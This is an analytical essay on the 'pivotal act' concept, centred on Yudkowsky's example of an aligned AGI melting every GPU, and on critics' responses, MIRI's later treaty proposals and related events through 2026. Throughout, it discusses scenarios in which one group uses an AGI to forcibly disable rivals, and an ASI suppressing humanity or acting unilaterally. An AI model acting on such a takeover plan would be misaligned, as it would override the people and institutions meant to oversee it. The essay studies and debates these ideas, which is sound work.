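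These later positions don't show what anyone wanted in 2021. But they count against the suspicion that people at MIRI were attached to forceful acts as a way to gain power, because those people gave up the version in which a small team would have held that power.

A critic in the New Statesman (2025) doubted that the change was sincere. Discussing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky had just published with Nate Soares of MIRI, the critic thought the plan was to make Yudkowsky look respectable by "sanding off his opinions", with "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time". On this account, his extreme statements were sincere, and the book only presented his views more mildly.

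The critic's example is inaccurate. In his 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky accepted airstrikes and some risk of nuclear war, but he did not propose nuclear strikes on data centres. The article shows that he was willing to endorse drastic government measures, which is a good reason not to treat all his alarming statements as hypothetical, but it doesn't show that he had secretly wanted anyone to melt the GPUs.

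### How far each of them went

| Who | Furthest level the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021–2022 | Necessity, with preparation a reasonable inference |
| MIRI, before it turned to a ban | Preparation in general, with no known choice of act |
| Bensinger, if the 2022 comments are his | Preparation, in the sense of thinking ahead |
| Wentworth, 2022 | Preparation, by no particular group |
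| Alexander, 2022 | Support for some act, but only if a team happened to be able to carry it out |
| At least a dozen people Critch met | Preparation, and for some perhaps endorsement, on Critch's word alone |
| Critch, 2022 | Preparation by humanity, but not by AGI developers |
| OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, 2022 | None, as far as Critch could tell |

Yudkowsky's intentions are the hardest to judge. He co-founded an organisation that worked towards an AGI able to end the danger, and he told Ngo that he had a more alignable act in mind, which he did not disclose. These facts suggest that he very probably wanted some competent group to be ready to carry it out, and they would do so even if he had never mentioned GPUs. The GPU example reveals only how much power he thought was needed and that he believed somebody would have to use it.

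## Did the examples alarm outsiders and damage the field's reputation?

Almost everyone who objected in writing to the GPU example already belonged to the field or followed it closely. Outsiders reacted strongly to Yudkowsky's March 2023 *Time* article, which called for a ban on large training runs, enforced by airstrike if necessary. Anyone who blames the GPU example for harming the field's reputation has to separate its effect from the article's.

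### How Critch expected the harm to happen

Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* is about a laboratory that plans to shut down every other AGI project by force once it has its own AGI. He argued that such a plan would do damage years before anyone could carry it out.

The trouble starts with hiring, because the laboratory needs staff who will accept, or at least tolerate, a very hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which become less willing to cooperate. The feeling of "us against the world" also weakens as the team grows and its members no longer all know one another. A new employee whose opinions are common outside the laboratory may then look like someone who might betray the plan, so colleagues start to distrust each other too.

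When staff change jobs, rival companies learn that the laboratory is willing to invade their property. Critch thought people at those companies would fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure them. They would also expect whoever built AGI first to control the future and impose their own theory of safety. Both fears would make them hurry and take more risks. If the laboratory still built AGI first, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or prepare a defence, and might act rashly and make extinction more likely.

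Critch offered this as a prediction and didn't name a company that had gone through it. His claims about hiring and trust are plausible for any organisation with an aggressive plan. His claim that fear leads to racing is less certain, because people under threat sometimes back down. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible future in which countries use sabotage and deterrence to slow AI development.

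Whether a threat speeds rivals up or slows them down probably depends on whether they can avoid it by stopping. A country that expects sabotage only if it builds something dangerous can protect itself that way, but a company that expects a rival to destroy its hardware as soon as the rival has AGI cannot, so it has a reason to build AGI first. Melting every GPU is the second kind of threat, since it would hit careful and careless owners alike.

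For the GPU example to start a race, though, an AI company would have to hear it and believe that a real competitor both intended something similar and could do it. Yudkowsky worked at a nonprofit, not at a company close to building AGI. Critch himself didn't think the leading laboratories accepted the argument for shutting down rivals by force, so in 2022 there was no obvious laboratory for the others to fear.

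Critch also warned that half-joking remarks about melting chip factories could "really freak people out" if they didn't realise that the speaker was exaggerating. Someone only has to repeat such a remark to a stranger for this to happen. This part of his argument applies most directly to the GPU example.

### "Thoroughly supervillain-y"

The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who feared that somebody might really try to burn all the GPUs made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's own words. They expected the AGI to lack the alignment or power needed to avoid catastrophic collateral damage. They also thought that the example encouraged racing, because anyone who didn't build AGI first could expect somebody else to burn their GPUs, and that it made the AI safety community "seem thoroughly supervillain-y".

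The worry about imitation is the weakest of these. Nobody can melt the world's GPUs without an AGI, and a group that had one could probably think of attacking its rivals on its own. The example could still do harm by persuading a nervous group that it had to act at once. The commenter wanted such a group to take its time and use its AGI to make more progress on alignment, while governments monitored computing power to keep reckless developers from catching up.

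Another reader strongly agreed, having come to believe that taking over the world was a core part of Yudkowsky's plan. When the reader asked about this on LessWrong, one user replied that they expected the first aligned AGI to set up global surveillance. The reader thought this sounded terrible and feared a totalitarian government that nobody could ever remove. A third user answered that an AGI wouldn't need prisons or executions, because it could make building a rival as hopeless as "trying to fight gravity". This was meant to reassure, but a newcomer might well find it more sinister than the example of melting chips.

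The most substantial reply came from someone who thought AGI organisations should plan more seriously for a pivotal act. The writer compared pivotal acts with nuclear deterrence, which was also an extreme response to a new technology, and argued that people who ruled them out were in effect treating a strategy that "sounds weirdly extreme" as worse than human extinction.

This is a good answer to someone who would give up a necessary act for appearances. But the original commenter thought the act was unnecessary and risky, so in their view the field was making itself look villainous for nothing. The comparison with nuclear weapons also does little to support a single group acting alone, since the person who replied wanted the major players to talk until they had a shared picture of what made sense.

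### The case against a taboo

The fullest argument for discussing pivotal acts despite how they sound appears in comments, apparently by Bensinger, under Critch's second essay. Bensinger distinguished between being less likely to cause a bad outcome and being less likely to suffer one. In his example, the FDA, the American medicines regulator, blocked COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. This reduced the risk that a test would hurt somebody, but he thought the lack of testing did much more harm.

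He applied the distinction to AGI projects. He was mildly sceptical that refusing to consider a pivotal act makes a project less likely to cause a disaster itself, and much more sceptical that it protects humanity from disasters in general, because someone else could still build a dangerous AGI. He therefore wanted Critch to both promote gentler approaches and reduce the stigma around pivotal acts.

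How well this argument works depends mainly on how likely a pivotal act is to be necessary. Let p be the chance that humanity can survive only if somebody carries one out. Suppose that a taboo on the subject raises the chance of survival by a if no such act is necessary, because rivals are calmer, and lowers it by b if one is, because nobody has prepared. The taboo is then worth having if

(1 − p) × a > p × b.

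With invented values of one percentage point for a and five for b, the two sides are equal when p is one in six. Someone who puts p at 5% should favour the taboo, because it gains 0.95 of a point and loses 0.25. Someone who puts p at 80% should oppose it, because it gains 0.2 of a point and loses 4. Bensinger saw a pivotal act as humanity's main hope, while his chief opponent in the thread thought planned pivotal acts were very unlikely to be the solution. They could have disagreed about the taboo even if they agreed completely about how much alarm the subject causes.

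The calculation omits the examples' effect on rival projects, which Bensinger's own argument gave him reason to worry about. He expected careful AGI projects to be much slower than careless ones and was reluctant to delay them further. If talk of pivotal acts makes the careless projects hurry, the careful ones have less time, including in cases where a pivotal act is necessary.

People were already avoiding the subject without a formal taboo. One commenter under Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* had stayed quiet partly from fear that "the Bad Guys will Get Ideas", and partly from an assumption that people better at mathematics and philosophy were considering the matter privately, which would leave it unexamined if everyone assumed the same. A reply recommended starting with private conversations among friends and moving to public posts once talking clearly had value and there was no strong reason to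 keep quiet. Someone who followed this advice would have less occasion for the ambiguous jokes that Critch disliked, and could still prepare for a pivotal act.

### Looking for a reaction outside the field

There is no clear public case of the GPU example damaging the field's reputation. If it had, there would probably be some trace, such as an AI executive citing the example to explain why a company had hurried, a researcher turning down a job at MIRI because of it, a university ending a partnership, or journalists and officials quoting it as a reason to distrust people who warn about AI. The recorded discussion of the example took place almost entirely on LessWrong and neighbouring forums.

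This is only modest evidence that the example did no harm, because people who find a community off-putting usually leave without explaining why, and companies seldom publish their reasons for racing. The example also had only a short time in which it could have had a separate effect. MIRI published the conversation with Ngo in November 2021, and the *Time* article appeared 16 months later. After that, people who disliked the idea of destroying computer hardware could object to a much more famous text.

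People who complain about the field's image usually give reasons other than its extreme examples. In the spring of 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cited a survey from two years earlier that asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's big mistakes. They mainly complained that the community relied too much on theoretical arguments and was too insular. Ngo, by then an independent researcher, said that outsiders would find it hard to know how far to trust the community's stated motives, especially when these led to "the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". Daniel Filan, of the AI evaluation group METR, asked people to imagine that the three biggest oil companies had all been started by people terrified of climate change.

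Ngo's concern would apply to a pivotal act, since a group that took control of the world's computing power would look power-hungry whatever its motives. But he was criticising an emphasis on fundraising and back-room deals. Transformer also described a sign at a March 2026 protest in San Francisco that read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". The article doesn't link the slogan to Yudkowsky, and by 2026 protesters could easily have learned elsewhere that AI companies depend on chips.

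Researchers could directly measure the effect on the public with an experiment. They could give one random group a short account of the case for worrying about AI, give another group the same account with the GPU example added, and ask both how much they trusted the people making the case. If half of the first group trusted them, about 1,600 people per group would usually be enough to detect a fall of five percentage points. A third group could see the example together with Yudkowsky's denial, which would help show whether the denial reassures anyone. Researchers would learn little from this experiment about how rival laboratories react, which was Critch's greater worry.

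### How people received the *Time* article

The ban Yudkowsky proposed in his *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, would also limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and governments would lower the limit over the years as algorithms improved. He allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries.

The sentences about enforcement attracted the most attention. In *bruce's Shortform*, bruce wrote as someone outside AI safety with no technical background and began by quoting them. In one, Yudkowsky advised governments to fear "a shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the ban.

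Many of the loudest critics called Yudkowsky's article an incitement to violence or compared him to the prophet of a doomsday cult. The technology writer Mike Solana said people in AI safety were about to get somebody killed. He also argued that they couldn't really believe their own warnings, because if he believed them, he would have turned to killing. The economist Tyler Cowen took Yudkowsky's directness as a sign that he was not so intelligent. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, respected Yudkowsky's honesty and looked down on people who predicted doom without saying such things. A sympathetic blogger thought the proposal was the only sane one for somebody with Yudkowsky's beliefs, but would have left out the two sentences that critics quoted most.

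Yudkowsky defended the wording of his *Time* article three years later in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He wrote that *Time* had given him one day to write it, and that he had thought "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" could only mean states defending an existing ban. He accused some opponents of inventing quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres, and wrote that there was no reason to use a nuclear weapon on one.

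He is right that the word "rogue" matters, because it implies a broken rule. Saying that he wanted to bomb data centres leaves out that condition and makes a last resort sound like a first step. Still, the critics didn't invent the violence, since a government following his advice would bomb a data centre if deterrence failed.

People remembered the airstrikes. A commenter under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* gave "Yudkowsky's airstrike" as an example of an extreme proposal for making AI go well.

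The article also attracted supporters. John Sherman had worked in television and video production for decades and knew nothing about AI until he came across the article. According to Transformer, he now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction. So although the article alarmed far more people than the GPU example did, its effect on the cause was not purely harmful.

### Why a treaty is different from a pivotal act

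Both proposals involve destroying other people's computers, but they differ in who would do it and what an owner could do to prevent it.

| | The GPU example | The *Time* proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses force? | A group with an AGI that it can control | Governments enforcing an international ban |
| By what means? | Nanomachines that the AGI designs | Tracking of chips, then conventional weapons as a last resort |
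| Against which hardware? | Every GPU, whatever its owner is doing | Large clusters that break the ban |
| Can an owner avoid it? | No | Yes, by obeying the ban |
| Does it require an aligned AGI? | Yes | No |

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argued for the treaty on the basis that lawful force should be predictable and avoidable. People who pay their taxes know that the state won't shoot them for not paying. Likewise, everyone would know in advance that the treaty required the expensive chips used for large AIs to be kept in a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. He compared this with the control of nuclear weapons, which slowed their spread without a world dictatorship.

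He used North Korea to show how the threat should work. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he said, diplomats should tell it that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. North Korea could avoid the attack even though it hadn't agreed to the rule, whereas someone who owned a GPU only to play games could do nothing to escape the nanomachines.

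A commenter on that essay agreed that predictable punishment differs from vigilantism but denied that this was the same as the difference between states and everyone else. The commenter argued that Parliament legitimately used force against Charles I in the English Civil War because it was upholding norms that the king had broken, and that governments are often capricious. Government backing would therefore not be enough to make a pivotal act lawful in Yudkowsky's sense. If a government secretly used an AGI to melt every other country's chips, the owners would have no more warning than if a private laboratory had done it.

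### MIRI's appeal to governments

By 2025, MIRI was publicly asking governments to stop developing superintelligence. *The Problem*, which introduces AI as an extinction threat, appeared on MIRI's website that February and reached forum readers the month before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. MIRI called human extinction the default outcome if governments did not intervene, and its research leaders put the chance above 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response.

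MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its governance report describes four possible paths. MIRI favours the one in which countries jointly develop the ability to monitor and restrict AI, which it calls an "off switch", and may later use it to halt frontier development. In the other three, the United States races to build superintelligence and control AI everywhere, governments mostly leave AI companies alone, or countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. The full report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all three. Readers who suspected MIRI of wanting one group to reach superintelligence first and control everybody else could now see it publicly reject a national version of that plan.

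MIRI's leaders also began seeking out people they had long ignored. Transformer reported that Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and that Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest the following month. In May, MIRI's Malo Bourgon discussed an international agreement on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). The episode's description mentioned the danger that superintelligence would concentrate power in the hands of whoever controlled it.

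A visit from a senator as well known as Sanders would be surprising if the GPU example had made MIRI disreputable everywhere. But he may never have heard of the example, and the meetings that took place don't show how many people declined one.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, which he had allegedly tried to break into. Transformer reported that officers found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had posted 34 messages to the public chat server of PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment.

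The attack revived the argument over whether people who warn of extinction are responsible for what their listeners do. Neither Transformer nor Yudkowsky's essay links the attack to the GPU example. The suspect's username, "Butlerian Jihadist", referred to a crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

Some opponents of AI regulation said criticism of AI amounts to "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes it likely that some unstable person will eventually turn violent. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky accepted that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to behave, and said they did. But he thought it would be foolish to let one disturbed person's possible reaction decide what everybody else may discuss. He also accused some advocates of faster AI development of taunting their opponents in the hope of provoking violence that would discredit them.

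His main argument against attacking AI companies was that it wouldn't work. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down DeepMind, Google would replace him, and if one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it had wanted. He argued that stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity, so only a rule that applied everywhere could help.

This argument is strong against a man with a petrol bomb but does not apply to a successful pivotal act. Melting every GPU, if it worked, would stop everyone at once. Yudkowsky's objection to unpredictable force does apply, whether or not the act would succeed. In 2021 and 2022 he had rejected the GPU example only because an AI capable of it would be too hard to align. If he had also said then that nobody should use force that its victims could not foresee or avoid, he would have given a much better answer to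 the people who found the example threatening, but he would also have ruled out many other pivotal acts.

Readers debated his claim that violence backfires. One reader had reviewed the research on protests a few months earlier and was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, 90% confident that peaceful ones do, and only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. Another distrusted such studies because people can be too afraid of a successful violent movement to call it violent, and because few academics want to publish findings that violence works. Both were discussing actual violence, so their evidence can't show how the public responds to a hypothetical violent act in an essay.

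Transformer found that AI safety insiders quickly condemned the attack, while many social media users outside Silicon Valley joked about it or cheered. The article attributed the jokes and cheering mostly to anger at powerful billionaires and worries about jobs and surveillance. Such posts are weak evidence of what most people think, but they suggest that extreme language about AI does not repel everyone outside the field.

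People can still lose their jobs over violent language. A little over two weeks after the Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement, it parted ways with him over podcast clips in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. The case is closer to the harm Critch feared from careless talk than anything recorded about the GPU example, because the Center ended the relationship out of concern for how a violent phrase reflected on its values.

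## Did the examples narrow the field's own thinking?

Some critics worried more about how the GPU example influenced what alignment researchers searched for than about how it looked to outsiders. If the best-known picture of success is one group carrying out one spectacular act, people may stop considering plans that involve many groups and have no decisive moment.

A 2022 LessWrong comment, apparently by the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, makes this case most directly. He suggested that people stop using the term "pivotal act" because he thought it created an artificial division between large and small actions and nudged people towards heroic ones, which are seldom what makes a complex system safe.

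He called the concept a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. Here the messy problem is how to lower the risk from AI in a world of competing companies and governments, and the tidy one is how to find a single act that ends the risk. The tidy problem is easier to think about because anyone can picture nanobots destroying GPUs and argue about whether they would work. But solving it requires an AI that can defeat everybody and is aligned the first time it matters, whereas even partial progress on the messy problem helps.

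Kulveit challenged readers to name any pivotal acts, or even pivotal events, from the past three billion years, to show how unusual such acts are. The person who replied, apparently Bensinger, thought this was a very weak argument because AGI would be new and past events are little guide to it. In a related exchange, he added that he was claiming such acts were necessary, not that they were common. If humanity must carry one out or die, their rarity suggests that its chances are poor, but is no reason to think it can survive without one.

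Kulveit's comparison with a nuclear power plant is more persuasive than his historical challenge. Engineers make a plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't set off others. He granted that armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down properly, but claimed that most safety comes from other kinds of intervention. The comparison fits a single AI company well, but it fits the world less well if anyone can build a reactor and one meltdown would kill everybody, which is roughly how Yudkowsky saw AGI.

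### Do small contributions add up?

Paul Christiano made a similar objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He shared much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, believing that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that the world might respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the danger. But he considered the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AIs could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger of unaligned ones, and use up the opportunities an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively, without any of these contributions having to be decisive. He thought the search for single acts led to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI laboratories should do.

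Another reader privately listed disagreements with *AGI Ruin* when it appeared and later compared the list with Christiano's. Both had doubted that a pivotal act by an aligned AI was the only way to stop people from creating unaligned ones.

Defenders of the concept replied that small improvements may never add up to safety. One wrote that humanity must somehow get out of the period of acute risk, and that many vague plans sound helpful but wouldn't achieve this even if people carried out all of them. Another complained that advocates of gradual change usually aim to gain a few months or years, don't specify how much time each proposal would gain, and then assume that enough proposals will make the world safe.

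Some invented numbers show how both sides could be right. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of destroying the world each year.

| What people do about it | Chance of catastrophe within 50 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.5% |
| Adopt twenty measures at once, each removing a tenth of the remaining annual risk, then stop | 46% |
| Keep improving, so that the annual risk halves every year | 19% |

The twenty measures cut the annual risk to about 1.2%, which is a great achievement, but the dangerous period doesn't end, so the risk keeps accumulating. In the last row, the danger fades without any pivotal act, and the total chance of catastrophe stays at about 19% however long one waits. Christiano's view requires real safety work to resemble the last row. The defenders complain that most proposals resemble the second row and that the people making them don't notice.

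The GPU example is useful against proposals such as a new code of conduct or a better benchmark. Someone who has pictured what it would take to stop every careless builder will ask how either of these would do it. Arbital's guarded definition of a pivotal act serves a similar purpose.

Kulveit thought this guarding had a drawback. As he understood the definition, it ruled out asking which small shifts would together change the situation, or considering a process with an 80% chance of getting another 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. The definition only keeps such a process from being called "pivotal", so researchers could still pursue it. But if they treat everything that isn't pivotal as a distraction, the definition has the effect he feared. That matters less if one careless developer is enough to destroy the world, because persuading most developers would then only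 delay the disaster.

### Critch's pivotal process

Critch wanted the same large change without relying on a single actor. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he separated the outcome, a world on a safer path, from the way people reach it. An outcome such as his "AI immune system" could result from one institution's pivotal act or from a pivotal process shared among several states and companies.

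He thought a process would be safer because it could change the world piece by piece. He also thought it would be easier, despite the extra coordination, because it would avoid the alarm and hiring problems he expected a laboratory to cause by planning a pivotal act. He did not predict that humanity would succeed.

The main reply, apparently Bensinger's, was that each extra step and participant adds a way for the plan to fail. He compared the likely results to Rube Goldberg machines, contraptions with so many moving parts that nobody can see which one produces the result or where the flaw is. He also worried about design by committee and delay. But he didn't want to exclude processes, and thought people should choose one if it turned out to be the most likely to succeed.

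Adding participants can weaken a plan if all of them must succeed, but not if any one of them is enough. A plan with ten necessary and independent steps, each 90% likely to work, has about a 35% chance of success. Ten independent efforts, any of which would be enough, have about a 65% chance even if each is only 10% likely to work. Critch's process contains some of each. Several companies could try to design the emitters, and only one would need to succeed, but a single country that refused to install them could leave a gap large enough for a rogue AI.

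### Which came first, the example or the outlook?

The charge of narrowing assumes that the concept of a pivotal act changed how people thought. In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), Kulveit traced the disagreement to differing intuitions about whether AI will develop through true jumps or merely steep slopes. He argued that these intuitions come more from a lifetime of technical thinking than from any particular evidence. In his account, someone who expects a jump in one respect soon expects jumps in others, and begins to sort everything into two categories, such as weak and strong systems or weak and pivotal acts. He judged that jumps were a strong component of 13 items in *AGI Ruin*, including all three that set out the argument about pivotal acts.

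If AI development is continuous, there will be systems of intermediate ability. An AI that is bad at deceiving people should appear before one that is good at it, so developers who keep testing for deception could notice the trend and halt training. They would have more than one try at alignment. Kulveit cautioned that continuity does not imply safety.

A commenter pointed out that even if AI progresses gradually, there is still some level of ability at which it could kill everyone and some level at which it could help people carry out a pivotal act. If the deadly level comes first, as Yudkowsky believed, gradual progress between the two makes no difference. Another critic of Kulveit's argument brought even this dispute about gradual progress back to concrete examples, because he or she thought the best way to show that useful abilities come first was to name an act that becomes possible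 before the danger does.

In his post, Kulveit treats the focus on pivotal acts as a result of expecting jumps. A comment below it, apparently also his, instead calls thinking in pivotal acts one of the "root causes" of seeing discontinuities everywhere. The two habits could reinforce each other, but if the post is closer to the truth, the GPU example mostly appealed to people who already expected jumps.

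Bensinger rejected the psychological explanation. He said his view followed from two ordinary beliefs: that AGI is an invention, which at some point starts to work, and that general intelligence is very powerful. By his account, too, his view did not come from the examples.

It is also unclear how much of the field thought in terms of pivotal acts. One reader gave up on Arbital's definition partly because it described the usage of "AI alignment researchers" in general, which the reader was about 95% sure meant half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. Christiano, Critch and Ngo all resisted the concept within a year of the GPU example's publication. Critch's alternative, pivotal processes, remained in use, and at least five LessWrong posts from the first four months of 2025 link to his essay on it.

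The example may have narrowed thinking in a more technical way. One alignment researcher noted that the "(in)famous" idea of melting all GPUs assumes a corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction and does the limited task its operators set, and had more hope for AIs that learn what humans value. People who judge every alignment method by whether it could produce an AI that safely melts GPUs may undervalue approaches that aren't meant to produce an obedient AI.

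### A political problem in technical form

Another critic objected that pivotal acts try to turn a political problem into a technological one. Stopping everyone from building AGI restricts their freedom. A society can broadly agree to such a restriction and enforce it on the minority who refuse, or a minority can impose it on everyone else by overwhelming force. The critic regarded "pivotal act" as a nice name for the second option. Even if the nanobots killed nobody, they would be a weapon, and people don't accept having weapons pointed at them for their own good. If the whole world did agree to the act, it would be regulation enforced by nanobots.

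Someone who thought pivotal acts were worth considering broadly agreed with a critic about their political character, but replied that every route to safety seemed to include a difficult step. For example, rules strict enough to stop people from training a dangerous AI across many home computers also looked quite authoritarian. The critic agreed that all the options were bad.

This objection identifies the largest gap in the GPU example, which doesn't explain why anybody would submit to the people who control the machines. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no realistic answer. But thinking about pivotal acts did not always lead people away from politics. The critic was commenting on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, which uses the concept to argue for regulation. According to the post, an aligned AGI lowers the risk of extinction only if somebody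 uses it to stop unaligned ones, and the laboratories apparently had no plans to do so. The post concludes that people who want to reduce the risk should work on global regulation of hardware and data.

MIRI's own writers eventually also took the political route, in *The Problem*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows how governments might act on such an appeal. One core goal is to monitor every data centre able to train a superintelligence. Some states will refuse to take part, and those that join won't trust one another, so inspectors would need to know where the existing chips are. Checks built into the chips are at an early stage, and the chips' owners could probably get round them if nobody else knew where the chips were.

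The proposal also explains why better defences, which were half of Critch's immune system, seem insufficient. Even if people could eventually secure all critical computer systems, AIs would probably be able to attack them before the work was finished. The proposal is a pivotal process in Critch's sense and is far more specific than his sketch, so such a process need not be vague. Like the GPU example, it focuses on chips, but governments would count them instead of melting them.

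### How people used the example later

Some readers treated the GPU example as a proposal and debated the engineering. The most thorough was the hardware specialist who had described the factory, contractors and delays that nanobots would involve. This commenter also compared a hacking version with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet's makers knew exactly which equipment they were attacking and apparently had the resources of two states, yet they destroyed only perhaps 10% of the centrifuges. An attack on GPUs would have to reach every competitor, including those whose machines were offline, and would miss the spare cards in storage. In the commenter's experience, thinking of a solution was less than 1% of the work of building a system, so a brilliant AI would save less time than people imagined.

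This is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AGI melts the world's chips within days of its creation. But it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument that any sufficient act needs great power, since such difficulties suggest that melting GPUs would take even more power.

Another commenter thought an ordinary person could come up with a pivotal act and suggested launching a nuclear weapon at every chip factory on Earth. A reply, apparently Yudkowsky's, said this would be big but not pivotal, because within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories or developed algorithms good enough for the old GPUs to suffice. The commenter had copied the most memorable part of the example, the destruction of hardware, but left out the part that was supposed to make the effect last.

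Reference pages encouraged this habit. The introductory article *What are "pivotal acts"?* gives the systematic destruction of computing hardware as its example, though it also explains that Yudkowsky had intended a more specific meaning. Issa Rice's personal wiki lists Yudkowsky's sentence about melting all GPUs first among its examples but omits his remark that he didn't plan to do it. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page has a list of posts and a notice that the page is a stub.

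In November 2023, Johannes C. Mayer complained in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* that many people equated pivotal acts with a dystopian plan to "deploy AGI to take over the world". He urged them to read Arbital's article and described a pivotal act with no single controlling body. The definition had always allowed for gentler acts, including Arbital's example of human uploads.

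In 2025, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about AI's dangers, proposed a replacement. *What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do* concerns one aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) that is about to improve itself extremely fast, or "foom". Barten thought that burning all GPUs, or subtly modifying them so that they couldn't train AI, was too focused on hardware and neglected people and power. He argued that people would rebel unless they understood why they could no longer make GPUs, so the ASI would have to suppress humanity forever. He thought this suppression was the real core of the traditional act and that nobody had made it explicit.

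His alternative was a "gentle foom". The ASI would demonstrate what it could do without harming anyone, tell society about the danger and the possibility of regulation, then switch itself off. People would decide for themselves whether to regulate AI and its hardware.

Barten was right that the slogan hides the need for lasting control. But Yudkowsky had already specified machines that would go on preventing new GPU clusters, and had counted governments' resistance as part of the problem. The gentler act would succeed only if, after the ASI switched itself off, every country chose to regulate and could enforce its choice. It also resembles Ngo's 2021 suggestion of alarming demonstrations for world leaders, which Yudkowsky had dismissed as superhuman manipulation.

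In the comments on Barten's post, readers still disagreed about what a pivotal act presupposes. One thought it was meant to buy time when nobody knew how to align a superintelligence. The reply was that somebody must be able to align one at least well enough to carry out the act.

Readers generally remembered that melting the GPUs was an example, and even the critic who called it a weapon conceded this. They more often forgot that Yudkowsky had an easier act in mind, that he thought the example required slightly more power than necessary, and that the effect had to last. Barten's proposal also gives some support to the claim that the examples narrowed the field's thinking. He rejected the violence, the secrecy and the focus on hardware, but he still imagined a single AI changing the course of history with one dramatic act.
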